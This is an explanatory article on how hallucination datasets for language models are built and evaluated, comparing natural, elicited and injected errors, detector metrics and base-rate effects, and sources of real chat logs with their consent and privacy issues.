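# Building hallucination datasets from real model outputs

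## What a hallucination dataset contains and where its errors come from

A hallucination dataset is a collection of texts written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with the hallucinations labeled. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the evidence it should rest on does not support. It usually looks just like the correct statements around it, because language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true or supported. Researchers use these datasets to compare how often different models hallucinate, and to train and test detectors, systems that report whether, or where, a model's output contains a hallucination.

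Finding the errors is the expensive part of building a dataset, because someone has to read a lot of correct text to collect a modest number of mistakes. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test set named HaluCheck, repeats the usual complaints that the errors models make on their own are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to annotate. HaluCheck's builders instead inserted errors into correct text, as many others had before them. A smaller group of researchers has continued to collect errors from real model outputs.

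### One item taken apart

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers from six models, in which paid annotators marked the errors. All the answers come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. One item begins with the question "how to prepare to get an ultrasound?"

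The input includes that question and an instruction to answer strictly from three passages and to decline if they lack the information. The passages are the evidence. According to one of them, the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound is between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, but the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The output is a short bulleted answer that includes advice to book between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures. The label consists of the conflicting words ("between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures"), a type ("evident conflict"), and a reason that compares the passage's wording with the answer's.

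The model took a range from the passage and attached it to the wrong thing. A hurried reader could miss this small error, since the passage also connects 20 to 32 weeks with good pictures. Someone editing a correct answer to make it wrong would probably not think of it.

The label has meaning only in relation to the passage, and it doesn't depend on whether 24 to 30 weeks is sound obstetric advice. In *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination datasets differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) say more generally that a hallucination is a property of the input, output, evidence and unit of judgement taken together, not a fixed property of a model. They write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *E* for the evidence. *E* can be a source supplied with the task, material found by a search, or knowledge of the world at a particular time, which they write as *W*ₜ. A proposition is supported, contradicted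 or undetermined relative to *E*.

### False, or only unsupported

Errors fall into two kinds, depending on the evidence they are checked against. A faithfulness error, such as the ultrasound bullet, is a statement that is contradicted or unsupported by the document or input the model was given. A factual error contradicts established facts about the world at a given date. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. The survey also counts as faithfulness errors answers that ignore the user's instruction, such as answering a question the model was told to translate, and answers that contradict themselves.

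For some years, the word "hallucination" has covered both text that isn't grounded in the input and text that is untrue. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the term widened from the first meaning to include the second as models became more capable. Using one word for both is a problem because a statement can be grounded in the input but untrue, or the reverse.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a model that wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when summarizing a news article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker". The added title and first name were correct. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries and found 862 that the articles didn't support, of which 441 were true. A dataset that counts every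 unsupported detail as an error would therefore record about twice as many errors in these summaries as one that counts only the false details.

A summary can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In a hypothetical example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary containing "water is odorless" would be unfaithful. A summary that repeated the passage would be faithful, even though the claim is false.

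Dataset builders need a rule for such cases. Niu and colleagues count true-but-unsupported details as hallucinations, because models often get fine detail wrong and are usually instructed not to add any in RAG applications. They also flag 1,928 of their 14,289 labelled passages as possibly true, so that users with a laxer standard can drop them. Bao and colleagues have a "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. An extra flag of this sort takes the annotator little effort and lets later users apply a different definition without relabelling everything.

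### How much text a label covers

A response label applies to the whole output, so the ultrasound answer would be labeled as containing a hallucination. This is enough to filter out bad answers or compare models, but it doesn't show where the error is or how much of the answer it affects. With sentence labels, the bullet about 3D ultrasounds would be labeled as a hallucination and the one before it would not.

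A span is a marked stretch of text inside the output, and it can be as short as a word. The span in the ultrasound item is eleven words long, but marking only "20 and 32" would have located the same mistake. Two annotators have no obvious reason to choose the same span.

A claim label instead applies to a single checkable proposition that a person or a program extracts from the output, such as "3D ultrasounds give the best pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy". The claim need not be a piece of the original text. The error rate depends on how the answer is split into claims. If one claim is wrong, the rate is 20% when the answer is split into five claims and 10% when it is split into ten. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against comparing claim-level results across datasets that split text by different rules.

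Span-level labels convert easily to response-level ones, because an answer with any marked span is labeled "hallucinated". Converting response-level labels to span-level ones requires reading the answer again.

### Natural, elicited and injected errors

Belikova and Rykov sort datasets by how the erroneous text got there, which they call provenance. They distinguish natural, semi-natural and synthetic data, though "elicited" is a more exact term for semi-natural data and "injected" for synthetic data.

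A natural error is one that a model makes while doing an ordinary task, without anyone asking for it or arranging it. The errors in RAGTruth's answers are natural because the models made them despite instructions to stick to the passages. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls such errors "organic" and holds that any test of detectors must have both organic errors and labels that people have verified.

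An elicited error is also a genuine mistake, but the researchers chose conditions that made mistakes likely. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages built this way. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes questions with reference answers. Other models, which are not told to be wrong, then answer the questions without seeing the passage. Finally, GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference and the passage and marks the words that disagree. About 50,000 of the items contain one marked span and only about 14,000 contain none, so errors are far more common than they would be for a user who put the right document in the prompt. The errors are mostly failures of memory, because the models had to answer from memory alone.

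An injected error is one that somebody put in on purpose, by editing correct text or by telling a model to write something false. The best-known example is *HaluEval*, for which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 plausible but wrong outputs. It also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to general queries, and human labelers found hallucinations in 977 of them. So "tested on HaluEval" can mean tested on injected errors or on ordinary responses.

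Researchers agree more on these distinctions than on what to call them. Rykov and colleagues list PsiloQA's answers as "natural" in their comparison of datasets, because they inserted no errors, but they call it a "synthetic" dataset in a heading of the same paper. A year later Belikova and Rykov, who had both worked on PsiloQA, classified it as "semi-natural". Readers who want to know where a dataset's errors came from therefore have to check how its builders obtained the outputs rather than rely on the label.

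### When the question is real too

"Authentic" data is a narrower category that puts a condition on the question as well as the answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) reserve the term for exchanges from real use, where a person asked a model a question for their own purposes and no researcher induced the error or collected the query.

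Most natural datasets do not meet this condition. When a researcher writes a question, or takes one from an older dataset, and a model gets it wrong, the error is natural but the data is not authentic. RAGTruth comes closer than most but still does not meet the condition. Its questions are from *MS MARCO* (2016), a collection of queries that people typed into Bing, so a real person did ask about ultrasounds. But that person was addressing a search engine, and people type differently there ("barack obama age" is an example from *MS MARCO*). Niu and colleagues selected the everyday topics, kept three passages for each question and wrote the instruction.

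Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu from a public log of a million conversations between people and models, recorded between April and August 2023. They took 400 conversations of two exchanges each and labelled all 800 question-and-answer pairs, of which 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. They argue that questions in older datasets are too simple and too alike to represent what users ask. That is plausible, but they did not test simulated questions alongside the real ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. AuthenHallu also leaves out languages other than English, conversations of any other length, very short and very long queries, and topics dominated by story writing or code, so it is not a representative sample of use.

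Real user queries do not guarantee natural errors. Belikova and Rykov classify HaluEval-Wild as semi-natural because its builders chose the user queries that were likely to make models fail.

### Testing detectors and measuring models

Researchers can test a detector by running it over a fixed set of model outputs and counting how often its verdicts match the labels, which are treated as correct. They can also use the labels to measure the models themselves, by calculating what share of each model's outputs contains an error.

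Many datasets are used both to test detectors and to compare models. Niu and colleagues used theirs for both, and found hallucinations in 1,953 of the 2,965 answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, against 406 from GPT-4. But a dataset designed for one use may not suit the other. To give detectors a hard test, Bao and colleagues kept passages whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about. GPT-4o's summaries of those passages contained an unwanted hallucination 39% of the time. That figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o errs in general, and Bao and colleagues warn that even the ranking of models may not hold outside the difficult cases. An error from a 2023 model can still be a fair test for a detector, but measuring a new model requires new outputs and labels.

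The scores in detector tests are calculated from four counts. Ren and colleagues prompted several language models, called judge models in this role, to judge the AuthenHallu answers, including Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The counts below follow from the percentages they published for Gemma-3-27B.

| | Annotators found a hallucination | Annotators found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
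| Gemma flagged the answer | 181 | 155 | 336 |
| Gemma passed the answer | 70 | 394 | 464 |
| Total | 251 | 549 | 800 |

Precision is the share of flags that were right: 181 / 336, or 53.9%. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged: 181 / 251, or 72.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flagged by mistake, here 155 / 549, or 28.2%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

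F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 61.7% for Gemma. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a detector with excellent recall and dreadful precision gets a poor F1. The formulas also work for smaller units. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, by counting flagged tokens in place of flagged answers.

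An F1 of 61.7% is hard to judge without the base rate, the share of items that contain a hallucination. A detector that flagged all 800 answers would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 31.4% (the base rate here) and an F1 of 47.8%. Three of the six models that Ren and colleagues tested individually beat that F1 by four points or less, and Mistral-7B fell below it, at 38.5%.

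## How injected errors differ from natural ones

A builder who injects errors doesn't have to search for them and knows from the start which items are meant to be wrong. But a detector may learn to recognize traces of the injection instead of the error itself, and so score well on the dataset but badly on ordinary model output. How serious this problem is depends on how the errors were injected and whether the detector was trained on them.

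### How to inject an error

Li and colleagues made the injected part of HaluEval in two steps, which they call sampling-then-filtering. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT a question, some background text and the right answer, and instructed it to write an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong. The instructions described ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or contradicting the background text. ChatGPT wrote two candidates, and they then prompted it to pick the more convincing one.

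The questions come from HotpotQA, an older dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The clean answers also come from HotpotQA and were written by people, while ChatGPT wrote the false half of the data. One question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The clean answer is "Arthur's Magazine" and the false one is "First for Women was started first."

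The other common method changes a few words in an existing text. For HADES, a 2022 dataset, the builders hid selected words and had a language model fill the gaps, as *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes. The new text may happen to be true, so people still have to check it.

A program can also change words by rule, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) did in *Fact over Fiction* to train a detector for translations from Sinhala into English. Their program took correct English translations and replaced a name with another of the same kind, changed a number, swapped a word for its antonym, or exchanged the subject and object, so that a manager who contacted a client became a client who contacted a manager. In a fifth method, a translation model rewrote the English sentence with its randomness increased. The program then compared the old and new sentences and marked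 the words that differed, which labeled every word without annotators.

### The traces that injection leaves

The two magazine answers also differ in length and form. The correct one is a 17-character name, and the false one is a 34-character sentence with a full stop. HotpotQA's answers are mostly names, dates and other short phrases, whereas ChatGPT tends to write sentences. A detector trained on enough of these pairs can learn to label long answers as false without using the background text or any knowledge of the subject. The filtering step doesn't prevent this, because it only compares ChatGPT's answers with each other.

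*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of errors in scientific peer reviews, has a similar imbalance. The researchers had a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite single sentences of human-written reviews to contain an error. They worried that detectors might learn Qwen's habits, so they also tested on errors inserted by Mistral and Llama models, and their main detector's F1 changed by only one or two points on average. This is good evidence that the detector wasn't relying on a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out a cue that all three share, since every version pairs false sentences written by a model with sound ones written by people.

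Word replacement avoids the length problem because the edited text is about as long as the original, but it leaves other traces. A dictionary antonym can be grammatical but still be a word nobody would use there. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found that a classifier could pick out many of their altered translations without seeing the Sinhala, and they suspect that odd antonyms and clumsy rewrites made this possible.

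### Wrong labels in both directions

The label on an injected item records what the builder tried to do, so it is wrong if the attempt failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their data is limited by ChatGPT's ability to follow a complicated instruction.

Attempts to inject an error sometimes fail to produce one. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of true and false bibliography entries and had language models, mainly GPT-5.1, invent some of the false ones. A later audit of one part of the dataset found that 23 of its 113 invented references were real papers. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke had to discard almost two thirds of their 31,768 random rewrites because the meaning had barely changed. Some harmless rewrites still got through. For example, their data counts a rewrite that replaces "said" with "stated" as a hallucination.

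HalluPeer automatically checks that each rewritten sentence means something different from the original. This removes failed edits, but a rewritten sentence can have a different meaning and still be true of the paper under review.

A dataset builder can also label text as clean when it already contains a natural error. Lin and colleagues knew that human reviewers make unsupported claims, so they kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the summary a senior reviewer writes before the decision. Two experts later read 1,161 unaltered reviews and found errors in 20 (1.7%), so the damage here is probably small. It would be much larger if the clean half were ordinary model output like AuthenHallu's, where almost a third of the answers were wrong.

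### Testing the same detectors on both kinds of error

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 natural answers from three models, chosen partly for their low overlap with the reference answers. The paper tests the same detectors on TRIVIA+ and on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth.

One detector was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned (trained further) on labeled answers from the same dataset as the test. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with a fixed prompt and no training on the task. One variant of this judge had three examples added to its prompt, and another used an automatically improved prompt. The last detector, SelfCheckGPT, has a model generate three more answers and treats disagreement between these and the original answer as a sign of error. The table gives F1 in percent.

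| Detector | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 99.6 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude judge | 82.5 | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Claude judge with examples | 82.8 | 62.8 | 69.2 |
| Claude judge, improved prompt | 84.3 | 53.8 | 67.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 86.9 | 34.6 | 67.5 |

Every detector scores above 80% on the injected errors and below 70% on the natural ones. The judge also scored below 70% on a fourth dataset, with 100 natural answers. The TRIVIA+ paper concludes that injected errors are easier to detect and make misleading benchmarks.

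But the datasets also differ in their base rates, and F1 rises with the base rate even if the detector behaves exactly the same. Write *p* for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

F1 = 2 × *p* × TPR / (*p* + *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

When error-free answers make up more of the test set, the same false-positive rate produces more false alarms for each actual error, which lowers both precision and F1.

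The paper prints precision, recall and accuracy, which are enough to recover the missing quantities. A detector's mistakes consist of missed errors, a share *p*(1 − recall) of all items, and false alarms, a share *p* × recall × (1/precision − 1). Together they must equal 1 − accuracy, so

*p* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

On RAGTruth, the judge has a precision of 48.2%, a recall of 85.6% and an accuracy of 80.6%, which together imply that 18% of the answers contain a hallucination. The judge therefore wrongly flags 16.8% of all answers, or about 21% of those without a hallucination. The same calculation gives hallucination rates of 50% for HaluEval and 35% for TRIVIA+. The last column below shows what F1 would be if half the answers in every test set contained a hallucination.

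| Detector | Test set | TPR | FPR | Published F1 | F1 at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | HaluEval | 87% | 24% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude judge | RAGTruth | 86% | 21% | 61.7 | 83 |
| Claude judge | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 69.4 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | HaluEval | 99% | 0.1% | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% | 67.1 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% | 66.3 | 75 |
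| SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval | 86% | 12% | 86.9 | 87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | RAGTruth | 92% | 73% | 34.6 | 69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | TRIVIA+ | 73% | 23% | 67.5 | 74 |

The judge catches nearly the same share of errors on RAGTruth as on HaluEval and raises slightly fewer false alarms, so the whole 21-point drop in its F1 comes from the difference in the base rate of errors between the two datasets. It does somewhat worse on TRIVIA+, but the decline is much smaller than the published scores suggest.

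The fine-tuned detector does worse on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ than on HaluEval. On HaluEval, it misses fewer than 1% of errors and almost never flags a sound answer. On RAGTruth, it misses 30% of errors and flags 9% of sound answers. On TRIVIA+, it flags 30% of sound answers.

The thresholds for the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT were set to maximize F1 on the test data, which overstates their performance and makes their rates depend slightly on the base rate. AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the published AUROC values are 0.999, 0.871 and 0.777 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.815, 0.825 and 0.766 for the judge. These values follow the same pattern as the recalculated rates.

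HaluEval's errors are no easier to detect than RAGTruth's for a model that has never seen the dataset, but a detector can very easily learn to spot them through fine-tuning. We would expect this if the false answers carry a trace of how they were written, since only the fine-tuned detector could have learned to recognize it.

SelfCheckGPT also did better on the injected errors, possibly because newly sampled answers rarely repeat a mistake made on request, while they might well repeat a natural one. But its AUROC differs more between the two natural datasets (0.586 on RAGTruth, 0.795 on TRIVIA+) than between HaluEval (0.906) and TRIVIA+, so the source of the errors can't be the only factor.

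HaluEval is also larger than TRIVIA+, with 20,000 items, and its passages are shorter, averaging 344 characters against 9,300, so a detector has less text to check. Passage length explains only part of the gap: on TRIVIA+ items with passages under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was still 72.5%. A cleaner experiment would inject errors into answers to RAGTruth's own questions, then train one detector on the injected errors and another on the natural ones.

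### Training on injected errors and testing on real ones

A detector that learns partly from traces may still learn something useful. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained detectors on injected errors in reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, and ran them on the 1,161 unaltered reviews from another, NeurIPS 2024. Two experts labeled the unaltered reviews by comparing them with the papers, without seeing any detector's output.

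| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

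After training, both Qwen models found more of the errors with fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold alone would not produce. So some of what they learned from injected errors carried over to real ones. But the larger model found only one more error and the smaller only two more, and with so few errors, even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run detection rate of about 83%. The drop in false alarms is better established.

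The experts found an error in 20 reviews. The trained Qwen3-32B raised 272 flags, of which 20 were correct. Separately, Lin and colleagues inspected 200 flags from their detector on NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. At these rates, a user would have to check between 13 and 18 flags, on average, to find one error. Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first screen and having a person or a stronger model check what it flags. Claude Opus 4.7 with only a prompt missed three errors but raised almost no false alarms, which makes it the better detector for most purposes.

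Lin and colleagues found that the ICLR-trained Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% on NeurIPS reviews with injected errors, but only 7% on real reviews. Most of the drop occurred because about half the reviews in the injected set contained an error, compared with 1.7% of the real ones. If half the real reviews had contained an error, the same detection and false-positive rates would have given a precision of 82%. The false-positive rate also rose, from about 13% to 22%, but this had much less effect. Reporting only precision or F1 on a balanced injected set therefore gives users very little idea of how many false alarms to expect.

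HalluPeer is also limited as a guide to building hallucination datasets. Lin and colleagues describe the NeurIPS reviews as human-written, so the 20 errors are reviewers' mistakes rather than a language model's. In the separate exercise, one reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another wrote "minimize" for "maximize". These mistakes look a lot like injected substitutions. It is unclear whether the training would help as much with language models' errors.

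### Comparing the errors themselves

Kim and colleagues' HALLMARK dataset contains both synthetic and natural false citations. Most are real bibliography entries with something changed, such as the authors, venue or a word of the title, but 108 come from audits of published papers. For nine types of error, Kim and colleagues compared the natural and synthetic entries by title length, number of authors and year. They detected no difference for six types. For the other three, the main difference was that natural entries listed two or three authors and synthetic ones three or four.

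Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too weak to establish that the two groups are alike. With only about 5 to 20 real entries of each type, it could have missed a substantial difference. It also covered only surface features.

Only 13% of the false citations made by altering a real entry had errors in several fields, compared with 79% of natural false citations. This is because a program that changes a venue leaves the title and authors intact, whereas language models often invent the whole reference. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 natural false citations by type and found that 40 were completely invented.

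In HALLMARK, natural errors may be easier to detect than injected ones. A rule-based checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside the dataset caught every entry with several broken fields but only 75% of those with one. In one part of the dataset, GPT-5.1 caught 89% of the natural false citations, 85% of the altered entries, and 66% of those that a language model had invented on request. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 94% of both the natural and the altered ones. However, the natural group has only 46 entries, all from audits, so it leaves out any false citations that the auditors missed, which are probably harder to detect.

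Machine translation researchers had raised similar doubts before. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke cite a 2023 study by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, who argued that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from the ones translation systems make. Real systems sometimes repeat themselves or produce fluent text unrelated to the source, and swapping a name or a number produces neither kind of error. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran their detector on translations of 1,485 sentences by eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. Nobody labeled those translations, so it's unknown how many flags were correct.

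Natural errors can also be unrepresentative if they come from old models. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, reviewed the datasets then in use and complained that many contained output from much weaker models, whose hallucinations were often extreme and easy to detect. They wanted datasets with the subtler errors of newer models. A well-made injected error might be closer to those than a natural error from an obsolete model.

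### When injection is the better tool

Injection makes most sense for errors that are too rare to collect. Lin and colleagues' experts had to read 58 reviews for each error they found, and most types of error would never have turned up often enough to study. Injection is also the only way to test whether a detector would catch a type of error before it occurs. HALLMARK includes three types that Kim and colleagues could not trace to any documented case, such as an entry that combines details of two or more papers.

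Injected errors are also useful for finding out why a detector fails. An altered citation usually has one fault, so a miss can be traced to that fault. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1 caught every invented venue but only 45% of the entries with another paper's authors and 58% of those with a slightly altered title. False citations from real model outputs would have shown this less clearly, since a detector that flags an entry with four broken fields may have detected only one of them.

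A third use of injected errors is training detectors to locate errors. Marking spans by hand is slow, but Obeysekara and Jayatilleke labeled every word by simply comparing two texts. Their labels are noisy and don't cover omissions, but a detector can learn from imperfect labels. For testing, a smaller set of natural errors that people have checked is more useful, because detectors are scored against the labels. If natural errors are scarce, it is reasonable to train on injected errors and keep the natural ones for testing.

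### A check for surface traces

Before releasing the data, a builder can look for traces of injection by training a classifier that cannot check whether the answers are true. Its input might be only each answer's length, sentence count and punctuation. A stronger version is given the full answer but not the question or the evidence. If the classifier can still tell the two groups apart, so can any detector trained on the data.

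Kim and colleagues tested HALLMARK with a simple classifier, a logistic regression that predicted each entry's label from eight features, including title length, number of authors, year and whether the entry had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). It was right 58.8% of the time, while always guessing the more common label would have been right 54.2% of the time. HALLMARK narrowly passed, because this 4.6-point margin was below the 5 points they had set as a sign of trouble.

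Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a classifier without the Sinhala source, and it reached an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.970 for the full detector. Most of the apparent ability to detect mistranslations therefore did not depend on seeing the text being translated.

They also removed the source from the full detector's input after training, and its AUROC fell to about 0.5. This shows only that this detector had come to rely on the source, not that the data was free of traces of the injection. A different detector might learn to use such traces instead. The check is therefore not very informative unless the classifier is trained from scratch without the source.

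All versions of a text, clean and altered, should go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the classifier can recognize test texts from training. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke split their data by source sentence for this reason.

A classifier score above chance does not always mean the data is faulty. Length also predicts natural errors, because a longer answer makes more claims that could be wrong. The builder should run the same classifier on a sample of natural errors from the same task and compare the scores. If length predicts errors far better in the injected set than in the natural one, the usual remedy is to put the clean text through the same process as the false text. For HaluEval, that would mean having ChatGPT also write out the correct answers as full sentences, then checking that they are still correct.

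## Where to obtain real model outputs

A dataset builder can look for natural errors in public chat logs, a company's private traffic, new runs of a model on ordinary tasks, or records of errors that caused trouble. The source determines whose questions the models were answering, how old the models are, and how much of the dataset the builder may publish.

### Public chat logs

AuthenHallu's conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected through a free website offering 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model or send the same message to two and compare the answers. They didn't have to register, and by accepting the terms of use they allowed the researchers to publish their conversations.

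Zheng and colleagues report that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) also describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. In AuthenHallu, one user asks what a bat costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.20 and the ball costs 20 cents more than the bat. This is a variant of a well-known trick puzzle, so the user was probably testing the model. The muddled algebra in the answer is a natural error, but most people wouldn't run into it.

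The mix of models is also uneven. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced the answers in 490,712 of the million conversations, mostly because it was the website's default model. GPT-4 produced the answers in 7,304. A random sample from the log is therefore about half Vicuna text from 2023. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the users' messages are useful without the answers, since researchers can run them through other models.

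WildChat is the other large log. To collect it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two free chatbots through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they had to accept a data-collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. The 2024 release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

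Zhao and colleagues think that many users worked in IT or found the link on Reddit, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from a registered account. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10% of user messages as toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access may also have drawn people with low incomes and people in countries that ban ChatGPT.

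The bigger problem for a hallucination dataset is that WildChat's users mostly asked for writing, and an output such as a short story contains very little for an annotator to check. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% began with a request for writing help or creative writing and only 6% with a request for factual information.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the private logs of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot for the general public. At the end of their study periods, simple fact lookups made up 49% of Copilot tasks and 17% of WildChat tasks. WildChat's mix of tasks most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users.

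Hicke and Tomlinson used a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025 and includes newer models. Its later months contain huge numbers of near-identical prompts for jobs such as translation, apparently sent by programs. Their main analysis excludes everything from September 2024 onward. A dataset builder who wants WildChat's most recent answers has to filter out these repeated prompts or accept the part of the log that least resembles conversation.

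### Conversations that people chose to share

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish ChatGPT conversations of their choice. The resulting collection has about 94,000 conversations, and 92% of its turns are in English. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several datasets, and it flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. People evidently select what they share. This selection could make hallucinations either rarer or more common in the collection, because a user might share an answer for being useful or for being absurdly wrong.

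Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat*, a newer collection of the same kind, by searching the Internet Archive for public share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. It contains 142,808 conversations dating from April 2023 to October 2025, with 102,740 from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. Requests for information are the largest category, at about 40%, so *ShareChat* suits fact-checking better than WildChat does. About half of the Perplexity and Grok conversations include links to the web pages the product cited, so an annotator can compare an answer with its sources.

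Reweighting a log until its topics match those of a better-known population may not correct for unusual users. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. After they matched pairs of collections on topic, type of task, the way users followed up, and length, its accuracy fell by only three to six points. The users in these collections differ in ways that the usual categories miss, and some of those differences may affect how often a model gets an answer wrong. Suh and Chang did not measure errors, so the size of any effect on hallucinations is unknown.

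### What users agreed to

WildChat's users explicitly agreed to publication, and visitors to the LMSYS website agreed through its terms of use. People who share a ChatGPT link make the text public, but that doesn't mean they agree to have it studied. Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and collected only public pages.

The datasets' licences also differ. Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu under LMSYS-Chat-1M's own licence agreement. WildChat-4.8M has an open licence that requires attribution. ShareChat's licence allows only noncommercial research and forbids attempts to identify users, and researchers must also follow each platform's terms. When the terms are unclear, dataset builders can publish conversation identifiers and labels and let others fetch the text from the original release.

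The publishers of all three logs tried to remove personal details, but software misses some. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that researchers found personal information in WildChat after its release and told the dataset's creators, who took steps to remove it. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that redaction alone cannot make conversation logs anonymous, because a few unusual details may identify the writer. It recommends controlling access and keeping less data.

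Redaction also makes some answers impossible to label. For example, an annotator can't fact-check a biography if the subject's name has been replaced with "NAME_1". Suh and Chang found placeholders like this in the user's messages in 28% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### A company's own traffic

Companies that run chatbots have the fullest record of ordinary use, and a few have recently described how they sample it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers cut off a real conversation partway through and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They can then check for bad behavior in replies that no user has seen. The same method would produce natural hallucinations from a new model in realistic settings.

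OpenAI says it first removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and reports only aggregate findings. The sample leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. It therefore probably contains too few faithfulness errors, because models can misrepresent attached files and many systems that answer from a company's documents run through an API.

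Hicke and Tomlinson sampled the Copilot logs in two ways. To study overall use, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day over six months. But frequent users contribute many more conversations than occasional ones, so this sample is of little use for studying individual users. They also grouped users by the number of days they were active, picked about 250 users from each group, and kept all their conversations. A hallucination dataset built by the first method would show what share of conversations contain an error. One built by the second would show whether occasional and heavy users meet different errors, though heavy users would be overrepresented until the groups were reweighted.

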